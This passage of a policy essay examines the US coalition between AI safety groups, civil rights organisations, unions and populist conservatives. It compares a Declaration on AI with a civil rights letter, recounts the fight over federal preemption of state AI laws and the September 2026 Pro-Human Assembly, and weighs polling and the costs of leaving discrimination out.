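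The text has no clause on discrimination, but that may not be why they stayed away. The list of participants also includes two people from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation that hadn't signed either, and the missing clause is unlikely to have put Heritage off. Large organisations may also be slow to approve a text that covers 33 subjects.

Gebru's absence is less puzzling, since she thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and the Declaration treats it as a danger that governments should prohibit. However, she and her colleagues don't avoid coalitions in general. DAIR, EPIC and the research institute Data & Society signed a separate statement alongside at least two organisations that also signed the Declaration. The AI Now Institute published that joint statement.

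### What civil rights organisations asked for

In July 2026, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and 29 other organisations sent their own demands to a commission of House Democrats. Most of those demands have a rough counterpart in the Declaration.

| Demand in the July letter | Closest principle in the Declaration |
|---|---|
| Bias testing and independent audits in hiring, housing, credit and other fields | Independent safety standards, and tests of chatbots for harm to mental health |
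| Disparate impact liability (for unjustified unequal outcomes, without proof of intent) | Liability for defects, misrepresentation and inadequate safety controls |
| No federal override of state AI laws | No exemption from regulatory oversight |
| A right for victims to sue, and enforcement by federal and state officials | Criminal penalties for some executives |
| Limits on the personal data that companies collect and keep | Rights to see, correct and delete personal data |
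| Training for workers and routes into new jobs | Broad sharing of AI's benefits |

The real difference is in the first two rows. An auditor working only from the Declaration could approve a hiring program that rejected qualified Black applicants twice as often as qualified white applicants, whereas the letter calls for the makers and users of such a program to face lawsuits.

The letter is just as one-sided. It doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of control, so laws that met all of its demands would still leave a laboratory free to build an AI system that nobody could switch off.

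Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is the only signatory of the letter that is close to AI safety. It employs a policy director who worries that advanced AI may be very difficult to control. By signing, the group backed bias testing, disparate impact liability and the defence of state laws. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode did not sign, but they may not have been asked, and not signing doesn't show that they oppose the demands.

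Four of the letter's 30 signatories had also signed the Declaration by April: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and Open MIC, which campaigns among technology companies' shareholders. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, supported both texts through two affiliated organisations. Its AI adviser says the tension between AI ethics and AI safety is counterproductive for both sides.

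### The fight over state laws

AI safety groups and civil rights groups have cooperated most successfully in defending states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The Senate's version tied the restriction to federal money for broadband. According to the Economic Policy Institute, both versions defined AI broadly enough to include automated decision-making systems, so they threatened laws on hiring software as well as laws on the most powerful models.

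Unions, civil rights groups, state attorneys general and members of Congress from both parties objected. So did AI safety organisations, including Encode, which was co-sponsoring California's bill SB 53. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

The senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the push for the restriction, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. A year later he was still working with the White House on another attempt, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*.

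House Republicans and the White House tried again in November 2025. *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, backlash erupts over push to block* (2025), a news report reposted by the blogger intuitivefred888, describes Trump's populist supporters and progressive advocates joining forces against them. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reports that Congress had still not acted the following month. President Trump then set up the task force that challenges state laws in court by executive order.

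The groups in this campaign agreed on a policy without agreeing on the reasons. A federal override threatened the state law each group favoured, so they could all oppose it without deciding which laws mattered most.

Opponents can split a coalition that includes both sides by offering exemptions. Suppose 40 of the 100 senators mainly want to save state laws that protect children, 25 want to save laws on catastrophic risk, and 35 want to save laws on discrimination. A bill that overrides all three kinds would lose 100 to 0, but one that spares the first two could pass 65 to 35.

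Trump's order already points in this direction by asking for a federal law that would override many state AI rules but not those on child safety. When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law, the department's head of civil rights said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (CleanTechnica, 2026).

Democrats may also be willing to bargain. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the commission that received the July letter, wants a federal standard. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* reports that he asks technology companies whether they would rather have rules from 17 states or from Congress. That argument appeals to companies mainly if the federal rules replace the state ones, which the letter asked him not to allow.

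### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute brought the coalition together again on September 15, 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Nearly 300 people attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Speakers and guests included religious leaders, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

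Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and escape human control. He wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and wanted the president to act alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

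Sanders and Bannon shared a fear, but their policies conflict. Sanders needs China's cooperation for his treaty, while Bannon wants to stop American chips, technology and knowledge from reaching China. At an event meant to defend human dignity against machines, Bannon also told the audience to "take all Chinese nationals out of the labs", which would mean dismissing researchers for their nationality, whatever they had done.

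The alliance has still given AI safety groups some influence they lacked. The Center for AI Safety incubated Humans First, a campaign group now chaired by Amy Kremer, a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement, according to The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026). In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Kremer and Bannon, urged the president to test and approve the most powerful models before their release, Axios reported. Trump would probably have ignored the same request from AI safety researchers alone. He has not granted his allies' request, and the day before the Assembly he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

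### How many voters share both concerns

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026, and 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, while 9% disagreed. Asked to choose between two approaches to AI, 80% preferred human control and strict accountability to fast development with few rules, including 89% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% of those who voted for Donald Trump.

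The choice between approaches was rather loaded because the first option combined human control with child protection, privacy and limits on concentrated power, so a voter who cared about only one of these had a reason to pick it. The published results don't include a question about discrimination.

In the Leadership Conference's survey, 75% of respondents would require companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that their systems do not discriminate. Support was strong in both parties, although the letter does not give figures for each.

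If both surveys are accurate and describe the same population, at least 44% of people support both policies, because 69% and 75% add up to 144%. The overlap could be as high as 69%. So a large group of voters wants both policies, even though neither the Declaration nor the letter includes both.

Both organisations campaign for the policies they asked about, and neither made respondents choose between those policies. When Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages, those about existential risk and inequality both did poorly, so voters may support both policies without caring enough about either to change their vote.

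### The price of breadth

Supporters of a broad coalition argue that disempowerment would end every other campaign. Participants in New Orleans kept telling one of the organisers that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got this one wrong. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, made a more practical case to Nguyen, saying that legislators can resist a single teachers' union but become nervous when other unions, churches and some of their own political allies make the same demand.

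Joining the coalition also doesn't require anyone to give up other causes. Weingarten's union signed both the Declaration and the Leadership Conference's letter. On this view, leaving discrimination out of one document does not hurt victims of discrimination, and it brings in allies who would not otherwise have joined.

Spitfire News makes the opposing argument that left-wing members of the coalition help to pass laws that the Trump administration and officials such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, may then enforce. Its example is the Kids Online Safety Act, whose Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, has strongly hinted that the bill's purpose is to keep information about transgender people from children. A law that gave the government more control over AI could likewise let officials decide which groups a chatbot may discuss.

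A coalition also bargains for the demands its members have agreed on. If addressing discrimination isn't one of them, negotiators can trade it away without breaking a promise, as in the example of the 100 senators. And AI ethics researchers have been hearing since 2016 that some larger danger has to come first.

Which argument is stronger depends on what the coalition is doing. Leaving out discrimination did little harm in the October 2025 statement, which had a single demand, or in the campaign against federal override, which protected state laws against discrimination without naming them. The omission does more harm in a document meant to describe a good future with AI, and it would do the most harm in negotiations over a federal law.

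It isn't clear that the Declaration had to leave out discrimination. According to Nguyen, 94% of participants approved even its least popular principle. If the drafters required that much support from a group of 90, six opponents could have blocked a clause. But Nguyen doesn't report whether anyone proposed a discrimination clause.

Conservatives might have accepted some versions of a rule against AI discrimination. The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI, America had better pay attention* endorses most of Sanders's fears but warns about regulators building "ESG-style subjective metrics" into AI, a reference to the environmental and social standards that some investors apply to companies. That is an objection to a way of measuring fairness, and a ban on treating people worse because of their race, sex or religion would not require such metrics. Such a ban could also appeal to conservatives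 because many recent language models favour Black and female applicants in hiring tests.

The Leadership Conference would have found that ban too weak, because it would not have covered software like the Dutch student grants algorithm, which discriminated without using data on anyone's origin.
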